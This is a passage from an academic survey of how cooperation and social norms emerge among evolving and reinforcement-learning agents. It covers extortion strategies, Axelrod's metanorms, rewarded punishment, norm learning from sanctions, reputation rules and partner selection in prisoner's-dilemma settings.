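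Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* that win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in long simulations with mutation and selection. However, it has trouble spreading among defectors. With a benefit b = 3 and a cost c = 1, it loses an average of 0.5 per round against a constant defector and must already make up half the population before it earns more than defectors do. Sigmund notes that a retaliatory strategy such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger must displace the defectors first.

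Boyd himself qualified the 1987 result in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. When mistakes are always possible, a strategy that never deliberately randomises can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Constant defection also meets this condition, so mistakes can stabilise defection as well as cooperation.

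A strategy can recover from mistakes and still fail to keep unconditional cooperators out. *Contrite tit-for-tat* accepts one round of retaliation after its own mistaken defection and then returns to cooperation. It invades defectors as easily as tit-for-tat does, but it doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators, so they can spread by drift and let defectors return. If a player misperceives its partner's cooperation as defection, the two can also go on punishing each other, each convinced that the other is to blame.

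### Extortioners as a step towards cooperation

An extortioner never earns less than its partner, but the table shows why extortion does not last in a large population. As extortioners become common, they meet each other more often, and each earns 0 when they do. A win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0.42 against an extortioner, half of what the extortioner earns in that game but more than extortioners earn against each other.

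Extortioners can nevertheless help a population escape from defection. They earn 0 against defectors, just as defectors do against one another, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they make up more than about 54% of a population of extortioners and defectors, a rare win-stay, lose-shift player earns more than 0 on average and spreads. Hilbe and colleagues simulated this with the imitation rule described above. When the only strategies were constant defection and win-stay, lose-shift, populations of all sizes mostly defected. Adding extortioners made win-stay, lose-shift the most common strategy in large enough populations. Adding tit-for-tat instead worked slightly better.

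Population size matters because agents do not play against themselves. A lone win-stay, lose-shift player in a population of M earns 0.42 from each of M − 1 extortioners. Each extortioner earns χ times as much from that player and nothing from the other extortioners, so the lone player earns more if M is greater than 1 + χ. With χ = 2, four agents are enough. With χ = 100, two win-stay, lose-shift players in a population of five average 0.51 and the three extortioners average 0.57. In a very large population with the same proportions, the averages would be 0.81 and 0.45.

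Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations in which agents could use any strategy based only on the previous round. They introduced ten million random mutants, one at a time, and each either took over the population or disappeared before the next arrived. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten agents. In populations of more than 20, strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift prevailed more than 98% of the time, although they make up only about 2% of the possible strategies. Average payoffs rose with population size.

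With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, extortion remained favoured in populations of up to about 20. In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay, lose-shift still became common, even though win-stay, lose-shift itself is not an equilibrium with these payoffs. After mutual defection, these strategies returned to cooperation only about 67% of the time, compared with 90% in the donation game, so the punishment for defecting lasted longer.

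The 98% figure is a share of the whole simulation, not the length of any one cooperative period. Its apparent conflict with García and van Veelen's endless cycles probably comes from differences in the mutants. Hilbe and colleagues gave each mutant random probabilities of cooperating, so nearly every newcomer behaved differently from the majority and earned a different payoff. García and van Veelen's programs never made mistakes, so many mutants behaved exactly like the majority and could drift. Real agents make mistakes, so the cycles may be less inevitable than the theorem suggests, although Lindgren found cycles even in simulations where players occasionally made mistakes.

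Other models support the conclusion that extortion is temporary within one population. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), generous strategies, which cooperate and forgive defection, replaced extortioners and dominated large populations. Szolnoki and Perc (2014) found that extortion was also temporary in spatial games when agents imitated one another.

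### Extortion between two populations

Extortioners have better prospects if their victims belong to a separate population, because extortioners then never meet each other. But once the victims always cooperate, an extortioner earns 2.29 per round and could earn 3 by always defecting. If the extortioners' population adapts quickly, defection replaces extortion, and the victims stop cooperating.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each playing the donation game (b = 3, c = 1) with the 20 symbionts living inside it. All started as unconditional cooperators. When both populations evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they exploited their hosts at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion. The hosts then earned more than the 2 per round available from mutual cooperation, and the symbionts earned close to 0. On average,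 the hosts' gain was more than ten times the symbionts'.

Biologists call this advantage of slow evolution the *Red King effect*. A host that demands a large share does well because its symbionts adapt to the demand before the host's own strategy has time to change, so the hosts don't need to foresee how symbionts will respond. Here, a difference in speed between two populations led to exploitation, whereas among Wolfe and Plotkin's learners, differences in speed helped a single population reach generous cooperation.

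### Strategies produced by training

More complicated strategies can resist extortion and still cooperate. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, held a tournament with 204 strategies and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Researchers had trained some of the strategies to maximise their scores. The table compares the best of these trained strategies with simpler ones.

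| Strategy | Rank by score | Payoff per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Extortioner (χ = 2) | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The extortioner beat most of its opponents but spent about two thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies cooperated with one another and resisted extortion, but behaved like extortioners towards many weaker opponents. A strategy that remembers only one round cannot adapt to its opponents in this way.

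When Knight and colleagues used the payoffs from these matches in the replicator equation, only high-ranking strategies survived. But the replicator equation does not introduce new strategies, so this did not test whether neutral newcomers could displace the survivors. The trained strategies may also have had an advantage because they were trained for tournaments of this kind.

Training has since produced other successful strategies, including "memory-two bilateral reciprocity", which remembers two rounds. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, it outperforms most known strategies in pairs and also dominates evolving populations. García and van Veelen argue that more sophisticated strategies cannot end the cycles when players make no mistakes, because their theorem covers every deterministic strategy, including ones that no computer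 could run. They think the amount of cooperation in a population depends more on which new strategies its members are likely to try.

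## When a learned regularity becomes a norm: sanctions and enforcement

Selection and learning can both produce populations in which nearly everyone cooperates, but those populations do not necessarily have a norm of cooperation. Most people in a village may carry umbrellas when it rains. This is a *regularity*, a pattern in what people do, but it is not a norm, because each villager would carry an umbrella whatever the others did, and nobody minds if a neighbour chooses to get wet.

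### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known definition of a convention in his 1969 book *Convention*. It applies to recurring situations in which people want to coordinate and can do so in more than one way. In such a situation, a regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Everyone must also know all this, know that the others know it, and so on.

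In *Norms of Cooperation*, Bicchieri (1990) defines a *social norm* as a regularity that almost everyone believes almost everyone else follows, and that almost everyone prefers to follow if almost everyone else does. For example, she wears proper shoes to a dinner party because she expects the other guests to wear them and prefers to do the same. If people would do best by conforming whatever others did, as with using umbrellas in the rain, the regularity is not a norm. She also imagines a small society with a strict norm of telling the truth. If a large group of liars moved in, the norm would probably disappear.

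A convention can meet both these conditions too. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri made a person's preference to conform also depend on believing that others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't.

Driving on the left is a clear example of a convention. A driver who expects others to keep left wants to keep left too, though everyone would do equally well if they all drove on the right. The danger of a crash is enough to keep most drivers on the left without any police.

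Two Q-learners that have settled into win-stay, lose-shift are a harder case. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, each does best by following the strategy as long as the other does, and they could have settled on grim trigger instead. But Lewis also required that nobody would gain if one other person behaved differently. Drivers meet this requirement, since nobody wants an oncoming car to switch sides, but the Q-learners don't. When players make occasional mistakes, each Q-learner would earn more if its partner always cooperated instead of playing win-stay, lose-shift.

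Win-stay, lose-shift does not look much like a norm either. After one player defects alone, the strategy prescribes the same move to the offender and the victim, so it restores cooperation without treating either as having done wrong.

### A norm or a price list

Suppose a fishing village limits each boat's catch. A boat that exceeds the limit gains 3, but a neighbour who sees this may impose a penalty of 9. A feedback-only learner will keep to the limit if it expects to be penalised more than a third of the time. It has no view on whether overfishing is wrong, so a village of such learners arguably has only expected gains and penalties rather than a norm.

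Bicchieri's argument supports that view. If people conform only to avoid a penalty, she writes, the penalty gives them a decisive reason to conform whatever others do, so their preference isn't conditional in the way a norm requires. Her example is a ban on smoking in public places. The learners in the village would behave the same way if a machine imposed the fines, and they would overfish on any night when it was too dark for them to be seen.

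But the village has no machine. Suppose one randomly chosen neighbour sees each offence. A villager then does best to comply if more than a third of the neighbours would punish, and to overfish otherwise. Compliance therefore depends on what others do, and it could collapse as the truth-telling norm did. The villagers would also meet Robert Axelrod's 1986 definition, under which a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting otherwise. This definition does not mention beliefs or motives, so agents that learn only from feedback can meet it.

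The second answer is more convincing for groups that do their own punishing. But the villagers' compliance depends on whether their neighbours punish, not on whether those neighbours keep to the limit themselves. Their compliance comes close to Bicchieri's definition only if they also expect one another to punish, so the case for calling this a norm depends on why people punish.

### The cost of punishing

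Punishing a neighbour might reduce the punisher's payoff by 2, through lost time or a lasting quarrel. Everyone gains if overfishing stops, but only the punisher bears this loss. This creates the *second-order problem*, in which a feedback-only learner tends to learn not to punish for the same reason that it learns not to cooperate in a single-round dilemma.

When two Q-learners play grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, the player who retaliates earns more by doing so. In a larger group, refusing to cooperate hurts cooperators as well as defectors. Groups can instead penalize individual defectors, but doing so usually lowers the punisher's own payoff.

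Axelrod modelled this problem in his *norms game*, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt and tested much more thoroughly. The game has 20 agents with two traits, *boldness* and *vengefulness*, each of which can be 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. In each round, every agent gets one opportunity to defect:

1. The opportunity comes with a random probability S, between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if its boldness is higher.
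2. A defector gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The defector loses 9 and the punisher loses 2.

After four rounds, the agents with the highest scores leave two offspring, those with the lowest leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations change the offspring's traits.

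Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse, leaving high boldness and little vengefulness. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. The norm collapses because punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, so vengefulness declines, and then bold agents do better than timid ones.

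Axelrod's remedy was a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. If an agent sees a defection and lets it pass, each of the 18 agents besides it and the defector may notice, again with probability S. Those who notice punish it with a probability equal to their vengefulness, with the same payoffs as before. In all five runs, the agents became vengeful and rarely defected.

### Why the metanorm fails in the long run

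When Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorm version 1,000 times, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed over longer runs.

The payoffs show why. If every agent always punishes, an agent that defects gains 3 and takes 1 from each of the others, which puts it 4 ahead of them. It can expect 19S punishments and a loss of 171S, while each of the others loses 2S by punishing it. Defecting therefore gives it an advantage only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%, so selection pushes boldness down to about that level. The nearest value the simulation allows is zero, at which nobody defects.

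Without defections, vengefulness no longer affects anyone's payoff. It can then drift, just as unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. If vengefulness is low enough when a bold agent appears, few others punish its defections, and boldness spreads.

The few defections that do happen also tend to be hard to see, so leniency is safe. If everyone else is fully vengeful, an agent that spares a defector saves 2 but loses an average of 9 × 18 × S = 162S. Leniency is therefore the better choice if S is below 1/81, or about 1.2%.

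Galan and Izquierdo then changed one feature of the model at a time:

| Change to the metanorm game | Result |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the mutation rate | The norm collapses sooner and recovers less often |
| One tenth of the cost of metapunishment, to both sides | The norm collapses quickly |
| Selection by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm has almost always collapsed in the long run |
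| Temptation of 10 instead of 3 | The norm holds in almost all runs |

The second change is arguably the most realistic. People may grumble at someone who arrives late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble at colleagues who don't complain.

The last result arises because a stronger temptation raises the level of boldness that selection favours to 11/169, or 6.5%. Defections then happen often enough, and visibly enough, that agents who let them go unpunished get caught, and vengefulness stays high. This is surprising, because a stronger temptation would be expected to make a norm harder to enforce.

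With Axelrod's own numbers, the norm is metastable. It eventually collapses wherever the population starts, because mutation can carry the population from any state to any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, a population whose members all had the same strategy would keep it forever.

Axelrod's remedy also relies on a single trait to govern both kinds of punishment. Nobody in the game punishes an agent for failing to metapunish. If each kind had its own trait, an agent that punished defectors but not those who let defectors go unpunished would lose no payoff to metapunishing and would risk no punishment for the omission, so metapunishment would probably disappear.

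These agents inherit their traits instead of learning. Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, attribute the long-run collapse partly to the noise that selection creates, and they replace selection with individual learning. Each of their agents keeps separate totals of what it has gained or lost by defecting, by punishing and by failing to punish. It becomes bolder if it has gained by defecting, and more vengeful if it has lost more by failing to punish than by punishing. Mahmoud and colleagues report that learners can establish a norm even when punishments vary with an offender's record. But these learners punish only because they have lost more by being lenient, so they respond to incentives in punishing as well as in defecting.

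### Paying learners to punish

Another solution is to reward punishers directly. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested this on groups of five Q-learners that used neural networks instead of tables. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, they could punish their own partner under *direct* punishment, or an agent from another pair under *third-party* punishment.

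Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target had just defected, the punisher also received a bounty, which was 7 in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each set-up 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds in each run.

Cooperation emerged under every combination of rules with the larger bounty and under none with the smaller one, where the agents did not learn to punish. Punishing a defector also improved an agent's public reputation, which could in principle attract partners, but this did not make up for a net loss of 3.

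Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both led to the most. But groups with direct punishment alone eventually earned the most in total, and groups with both kinds earned the least. Agents with third-party punishment never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, which reduced total earnings, and groups with both kinds had twice as many opportunities to make this mistake.

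For about the first 140 episodes, direct punishers often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation rose rapidly from about episode 350. As defectors became scarce, so did bounties, and punishment fell to the lowest level of any set-up. The remaining defectors then faced less risk of punishment, and cooperation levelled off lower than it did under third-party punishment.

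In this experiment, the agents learned whether to cooperate and whom to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi supplied the bounty and the definition of a just punishment. The results therefore show that self-interested learners will enforce a rule if someone else writes it and rewards them for enforcing it.

### Why a pointless rule can help

Enforcing a rule is also a practical skill that agents have to learn. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, using a simulated world where agents see only coloured pixels and have to learn everything else. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gather berries of 24 colours. Each berry gives a reward of 4, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts to get only 1 from each berry. The delay makes it very hard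 to work out which colour was responsible.

Agents can fire a beam that costs them 20 and takes 35 from whomever it hits. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No rule.** Nobody gains by punishing.
- **An important rule.** An agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Hitting it brings the punisher 35, for a net gain of 15.
- **An added silly rule.** Eating one particular harmless berry also marks an agent, with the same bounty.

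Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the important rule, they first became better at hitting marked agents and then began to avoid the forbidden berry. They had to learn enforcement first, because agents have no reason to obey a rule that nobody can enforce.

Adding the silly rule doubled the number of forbidden berries, and at first the agents ate more of them. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with only the important rule, and they spent longer free of poison. Their total earnings were significantly higher in the third and fourth tenths of training (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003), even though every successful punishment lowers the group's total earnings by 20. This advantage in earnings did not last until the end of training. However, some populations without the silly rule, but none with it, relapsed into punishing innocent agents, which lowered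 the group's total earnings by 55 each time.

The likely reason is that with two forbidden berries, the agents see more violations and so learn sooner how to recognise and punish them. Galan and Izquierdo's result about temptation is similar, since agents keep enforcing a norm when others break it more often.

The agents learned to obey and enforce the two rules, but the rules did not emerge from their behaviour. The environment specified which berries were forbidden and rewarded agents for each punishment. Köster and colleagues compare this set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and private individuals enforced it. Dasgupta and Musolesi add that berries were plentiful, so obeying the important rule was in each agent's interest. The experiment therefore does not show that silly rules would help agents enforce cooperation in a social dilemma.

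### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which nobody gives the agents rules to follow. In one of its two games, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant a bush in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so a field of one colour produces berries three times as fast as an even mixture. Half the agents get a reward of 2 from red berries and 1 from the others, while the other half get 2 from green and 1 from the others. The agents therefore need to agree on a colour, and each would prefer the others to do the planting.

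Agents can zap one another. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards subtracts 10 from its reward and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Every agent learns of every zap, along with what the punisher saw just before it. Each agent uses these records to train a *classifier*, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour the agent is seeing. The agent then gets a bonus of 0.2 for zapping someone when its classifier predicts punishment, and loses 0.4 when it does not.

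The comparison groups used the same learning method without the classifier or the bonus. Over 20 runs, the agents with classifiers earned more in total, even after subtracting what they lost by being zapped, and the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average. They did better because they zapped different agents, such as those that ate without planting or planted the wrong colour. They did not zap more often than the comparison groups. Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar improvement over ten runs of a second game, in which agents choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

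Chance determines what a group first punishes. If agents zap those who plant one colour of berry slightly more often early in training, the classifiers learn this pattern, and the bonus leads all the agents to zap those planters more. Some groups settled on planting blue, which is no agent's favourite. Every agent still earns more from a blue field than from an even mixture of colours, because the berries grow three times as fast, and this outweighs the loss of the occasional favourite berry. But half the agents would earn more from a red field than from a blue one, and the others would earn the same.

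Three further tests changed parts of the design in the pollution game:

- When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, earnings rose early and then fell sharply. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped them partway through.
- When agents learned only from zaps they saw themselves, they did better than the comparison groups but worse than with public records.
- When the bonus and the penalty were equal, earnings fell slightly.

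The first result may have the same cause as the collapse of Axelrod's metanorm. Once a group has suppressed a behaviour, the classifiers no longer receive examples of it and may stop classifying it as punishable, so it can return. Vinitsky and colleagues could not confirm this. They suggest that the classifiers may instead learn to classify cooperators as punishable because agents still zap them at random.

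Unlike the agents in the bounty experiments, these agents learned the content of their norms. But their designers built in the motive to punish with the group, so they are not feedback-only learners in the full sense. The bonus also makes their enforcement conditional, much as Bicchieri's definition requires. An agent would earn it for joining in whether the group began by punishing those who planted red or those who planted green.

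### Agents that expect to find norms

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents took millions of steps to learn their norms from punishment. The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) learn much faster because they assume from the start that the others share some set of norms and only have to infer which ones. They do this without any punishment.

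Suppose a learner gives a 5% chance to a rule against taking apples from other agents' land. It expects agents to walk past such an apple 95% of the time if the rule exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each time it sees an agent walk past, it multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 95/20, or 4.75. After four sightings, it gives the rule a 96% chance.

The agent's reward is its ordinary payoff minus a penalty for each violation, weighted by its confidence that the rule exists. If the penalty is 5 and the agent is 96% confident, taking the apple subtracts 4.8 from its reward. The agent has *internalised* the norm, because breaking it lowers its reward even when nobody is watching.

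Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one learner among three experienced agents in a world with apples and a river that needs cleaning. The experienced agents followed five rules, and the learner considered 68 candidates. After 300 steps, it had on average accepted 83% of the real rules. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, so it had also accepted about nine rules that nobody followed. In some runs it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others kept the river clean enough that it never saw anyone move in those conditions.

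When the experienced agents followed the rules, the group's earnings kept growing. When they followed none, the apple fields soon dried out and earnings suffered. Most of this benefit seems to have come from the duty to clean the river.

Only some of the rules survived when new agents replaced old ones. A ban on eating too many apples persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties that applied to a single role, such as cleaning, often disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from, and agents that were unsure of a duty sometimes abandoned it halfway, which made the duty harder for others to recognise.

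Norms also emerged among three learners that started without any. Each occasionally followed a rule to see whether it held, and the others took this as evidence for the rule. They came to agree on a set of norms, many of them silly. We would expect this from the design, because the penalty for violating a rule depends on how strongly an agent believes in it, not on whether the rule does any good.

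Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents meet both of Bicchieri's original conditions more clearly than any other learner. They expect others to conform, and if others stopped, the agents would become less confident in the rule and lose their reason to follow it. By contrast, Tennant and colleagues' kind learner received a reward of 5 for cooperating, whatever anyone else did.

They also avoid the second-order problem, because no agent has to give up reward to punish others. But every agent in these experiments had a built-in penalty for violating norms. A feedback-only learner could infer the same rules just as quickly, predict where the others would leave apples uneaten, and take those apples without being punished. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose adding sanctions for agents of this kind, which would bring back the question of who gives up reward to impose them.

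## Reputation and the choice of partners

In a large anonymous group, one member's move barely changes how others later treat that member, so an agent that learns only from feedback gains almost nothing by cooperating. Reputation can make an agent's later treatment depend on its past moves through *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those who have helped others. A learner that helps one stranger today may then get help from a different stranger tomorrow.

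*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) describes the usual model, in which a donor decides whether to help a recipient. Observers then use a shared rule to update the donor's reputation, which is either good or bad in the simplest versions. In most of the experiments below, both players are donor and recipient at once, as in the donation game.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced the simplest rule, *image scoring*, in 1998. It gives a good reputation to anyone who helps and a bad one to anyone who refuses. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) classes this as a first-order rule because only the donor's action counts. Second-order rules such as *stern judging* also use the recipient's reputation.

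| What the donor did | Image scoring | Stern judging | The "leading eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Bad | Varies |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good if the donor was good; otherwise varies |

Suppose Ben refuses to help Ann, who has a good reputation, and so gets a bad one. Carl then refuses to help Ben for that reason. Under image scoring, Carl gets a bad reputation too, although he was only reciprocating. If Dora refuses to help Carl, she gets one as well. Carl could protect his reputation by helping Ben, but then Ben would lose nothing by refusing Ann.

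Under image scoring, a feedback-only learner also never has a reason to help only good recipients. Helping costs it c and improves its reputation by the same amount whoever the recipient is. It therefore does best to help everyone if a good reputation is worth more than c, and no one otherwise. Two Q-learners abandon tit-for-tat for much the same reason.

The *leading eight*, which include stern judging, are combinations of a judging rule and a strategy that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified as able to keep cooperation high and resist invasion. Under all of them, a good donor can punish a bad recipient by refusing to help and still stay good, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. They differ in how observers judge three cases: a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses to help a bad recipient.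 Each case has two possible judgments, good or bad, which gives eight combinations.

### A good rule that learners fail to use

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Q-learners could use stern judging. Ten agents met in random pairs and played the donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. A central observer applied the rule with almost no errors, so the agents had to learn only whom to help. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant exploration rate of 10%.

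Under stern judging, the Q-learners learned to defect, and they did hardly any better than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only 40%. Theory had given good reason to expect more. If everyone helps good partners and refuses bad ones, no other strategy can invade under stern judging, and models in which agents imitate one another predict 70–75% cooperation in a group of this size.

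*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that the classical analyses test whether an established rule resists invasion, not whether learners can arrive at that rule. Defection is still an equilibrium under stern judging, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody helps anybody. Reputation also carries no information among constant defectors. An agent is rated good for refusing a bad partner and bad for refusing a good one, so about half of the defectors are rated good at any moment.

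The learners also have to agree on what the labels mean, since they have no built-in rule to help "good" partners. A group that helped only "bad" partners would cooperate just as well. Under stern judging, helping a bad partner or refusing a good one makes an agent bad, so everyone in this group would be bad and would therefore get help.

### Seeds and introspection

As a first remedy, Anastassacos and colleagues added *seeds*, fixed agents that always help good partners and refuse bad ones. Cooperation rose abruptly when seeds made up 20% of the group.

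A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a learner's partners are all either seeds or constant defectors. Helping a good partner lowers the learner's payoff by 1, and the resulting good reputation raises it by 5 in the next round if the learner meets a seed. With γ = 0.99, helping is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a seed is above 1/(0.99 × 5), or about 20%. In a group of ten, that chance is 1/9 (11%) with one seed and 2/9 (22%) with two.

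The learners came to follow the same rule as the seeds rather than help everyone, because under stern judging an agent loses its good reputation by helping a bad partner. Seeds therefore work better in the prisoner's dilemma than Cardillo and Masuda's zealots, who cooperated unconditionally.

The second remedy was *introspection*. Each agent's reward became a weighted average of its real payoff and the payoff it would get by playing a copy of itself. Two copies that help each other get 4 each, and two that refuse get 0. Leaving reputation aside, helping raises the agent's reward if the imagined payoff's weight is above c/b, or 20%. Introspection alone raised cooperation to 75% at most, because some learners helped only "good" partners while others helped only "bad" ones. Adding a few seeds was enough to get the learners to agree on which label to help.

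In a harder version, a randomly chosen agent replaced the central observer in judging each encounter. The agent had to learn its rule for judging and received no reward for judging.

| Who judges | Remedy | Cooperation (benefit 5, cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Central observer | None | Close to none |
| Central observer | Introspection | Up to 75% |
| Central observer | Introspection and 5% seeds | At least 90% |
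| The agents themselves | None | Close to none |
| The agents themselves | 50% seeds | 30% among the learners |
| The agents themselves | Introspection and 50% seeds | 80% |

In the last case, the agents settled on image scoring, a workable rule for judging one another, about 75% of the time, but half the group had to be seeds for this to happen.

Seeds do not change the learners' rewards, so the learners still count as learning only from feedback. But the seeds follow rules, and the central observer judges others by a standard that no payoff can change. With a central observer, the group's cooperation therefore depends on norms that someone else supplied.

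Introspection changes the learner itself by rewarding the agent for what would happen if its partner acted as it does, which is close to the moral question "What if everyone did that?" One could reply that the imagined payoff is still the agent's own and does not refer to anyone else's welfare. Anastassacos and colleagues compare introspection to a population where agents tend to meet others like themselves. In such a population, the imagined payoff would predict real payoffs fairly well, and an ordinary learner would discover this from feedback.

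However, the agents in the experiment met at random, so the forecast was wrong, and their designers rewarded them for acting as if it were right. Treating the forecast as right is a minimal assumption about how to act, and an agent that holds it is no longer learning only from the payoffs it receives.

### When a good reputation is worth its cost

Geng and colleagues reached a more hopeful result. In their model, each agent knows its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. Observers use image scoring. Suppose everyone helps partners they take to be good and refuses the rest. This pattern is asymptotically stable if

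γq > c/b.

An agent that refuses to help a good partner saves c now. In the next round, its new partner will know about the refusal with probability q and, if so, will withhold b. The expected discounted loss is γqb, so helping is better if γqb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition is γq > 1/3. If γ = 0.9, agents need to know their partners' reputations at least 37% of the time. If γ = 0.5, they need to know them 67% of the time, and if γ is 1/3 or less, even perfect information is not enough. For example, with γ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, steady helping is worth 20 and refusing once is worth 19.65. If q falls to 0.3, refusing once is worth 20.19, which is more than steady helping, so cooperation breaks down.

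When agents always know one another's reputations, all of the leading eight are stable if γ > c/b, the same threshold as for grim trigger in a pair. The ten Q-learners under stern judging easily met this condition, with γ = 0.99 and c/b = 0.2, but they never started cooperating. This is compatible with the stability condition, which shows only that learners will keep cooperating once they have started.

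But Geng and colleagues also simulated 100 learners with b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, and these moved from constant defection to cooperation. One likely reason is that the agents had to refuse bad partners and learned only whether to help good ones, so they did not have to agree on what the labels meant. The restriction also hides the flaw in image scoring, because learners free to choose would have done best by helping bad partners too.

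The restriction also makes a good reputation valuable from the start, because even an agent that otherwise acts at random will help good partners half the time and never help bad ones. A good reputation is worth about 0.9 × 5/2 = 2.25 in the next round, more than the 1 an agent gives up to earn it. The agents had time to learn this because their exploration rate started at 100% and fell gradually to 1%. In the 2021 experiment, exploring agents helped good and bad partners equally often, so their exploration gave the others no reason to want a good reputation.

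Geng and colleagues credit the random variation in small batches of experience, which also helped pairs of learners escape from defection. They report that learners can also reach each of the leading eight from constant defection. The 2021 learners may therefore have failed partly because of their settings, and reputation may be less fragile than the experiment suggests.

### Choosing whom to meet

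Agents can also use what they know about others to decide whom to play. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) gave Q-learners this choice in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, every agent saw what all the others had done in their latest game and picked a partner, who could not refuse. The two then played, each knowing the other's last move.

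When the experimenters paired the agents at random, they quickly learned always to defect. When the agents chose their partners, they went through four phases:

1. **Defection.** The agents have not yet learned to choose well, so cooperating does not attract partners and nearly everyone defects.
2. **Exploitation.** From about episode 2,500, agents seek out partners who cooperated last time and defect against them. But this also means that cooperators play more games, which gives them more chances to earn.
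3. **Retaliation.** From about episode 5,000, more agents copy their partner's last move, and exploiters earn less. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation is the most common outcome.
4. **Cooperation.** After about 15,000 episodes, most agents play tit-for-tat and a large majority of games end in mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-tat survives in this larger group, although two Q-learners that meet only each other always abandon it. A partner in the group that defected last time may well be one that always defects, so cooperating with it would be a waste.

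But after a tit-for-tat player punishes a defector, the latest move that others can see is a defection, so fewer of them choose that player as a partner. Image scoring leads to the same mistake about Carl. In one example from the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most because they kept a clean record while others did the punishing, which is another version of the second-order problem.

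The amount of exploration also had to be within a certain range. Agents that explored more moved through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. Those that explored too little had not reached cooperation after twice as many episodes.

### Why variety matters

Partner choice can favour cooperation even among agents that cannot retaliate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses agents that each learn a single probability of cooperating and use it with everyone. They learn by *policy gradient*, which shifts the probability towards actions followed by higher total rewards. Under a fixed rule called *out-for-tat*, two partners stay together if both cooperated, and otherwise the learner gets a random new partner.

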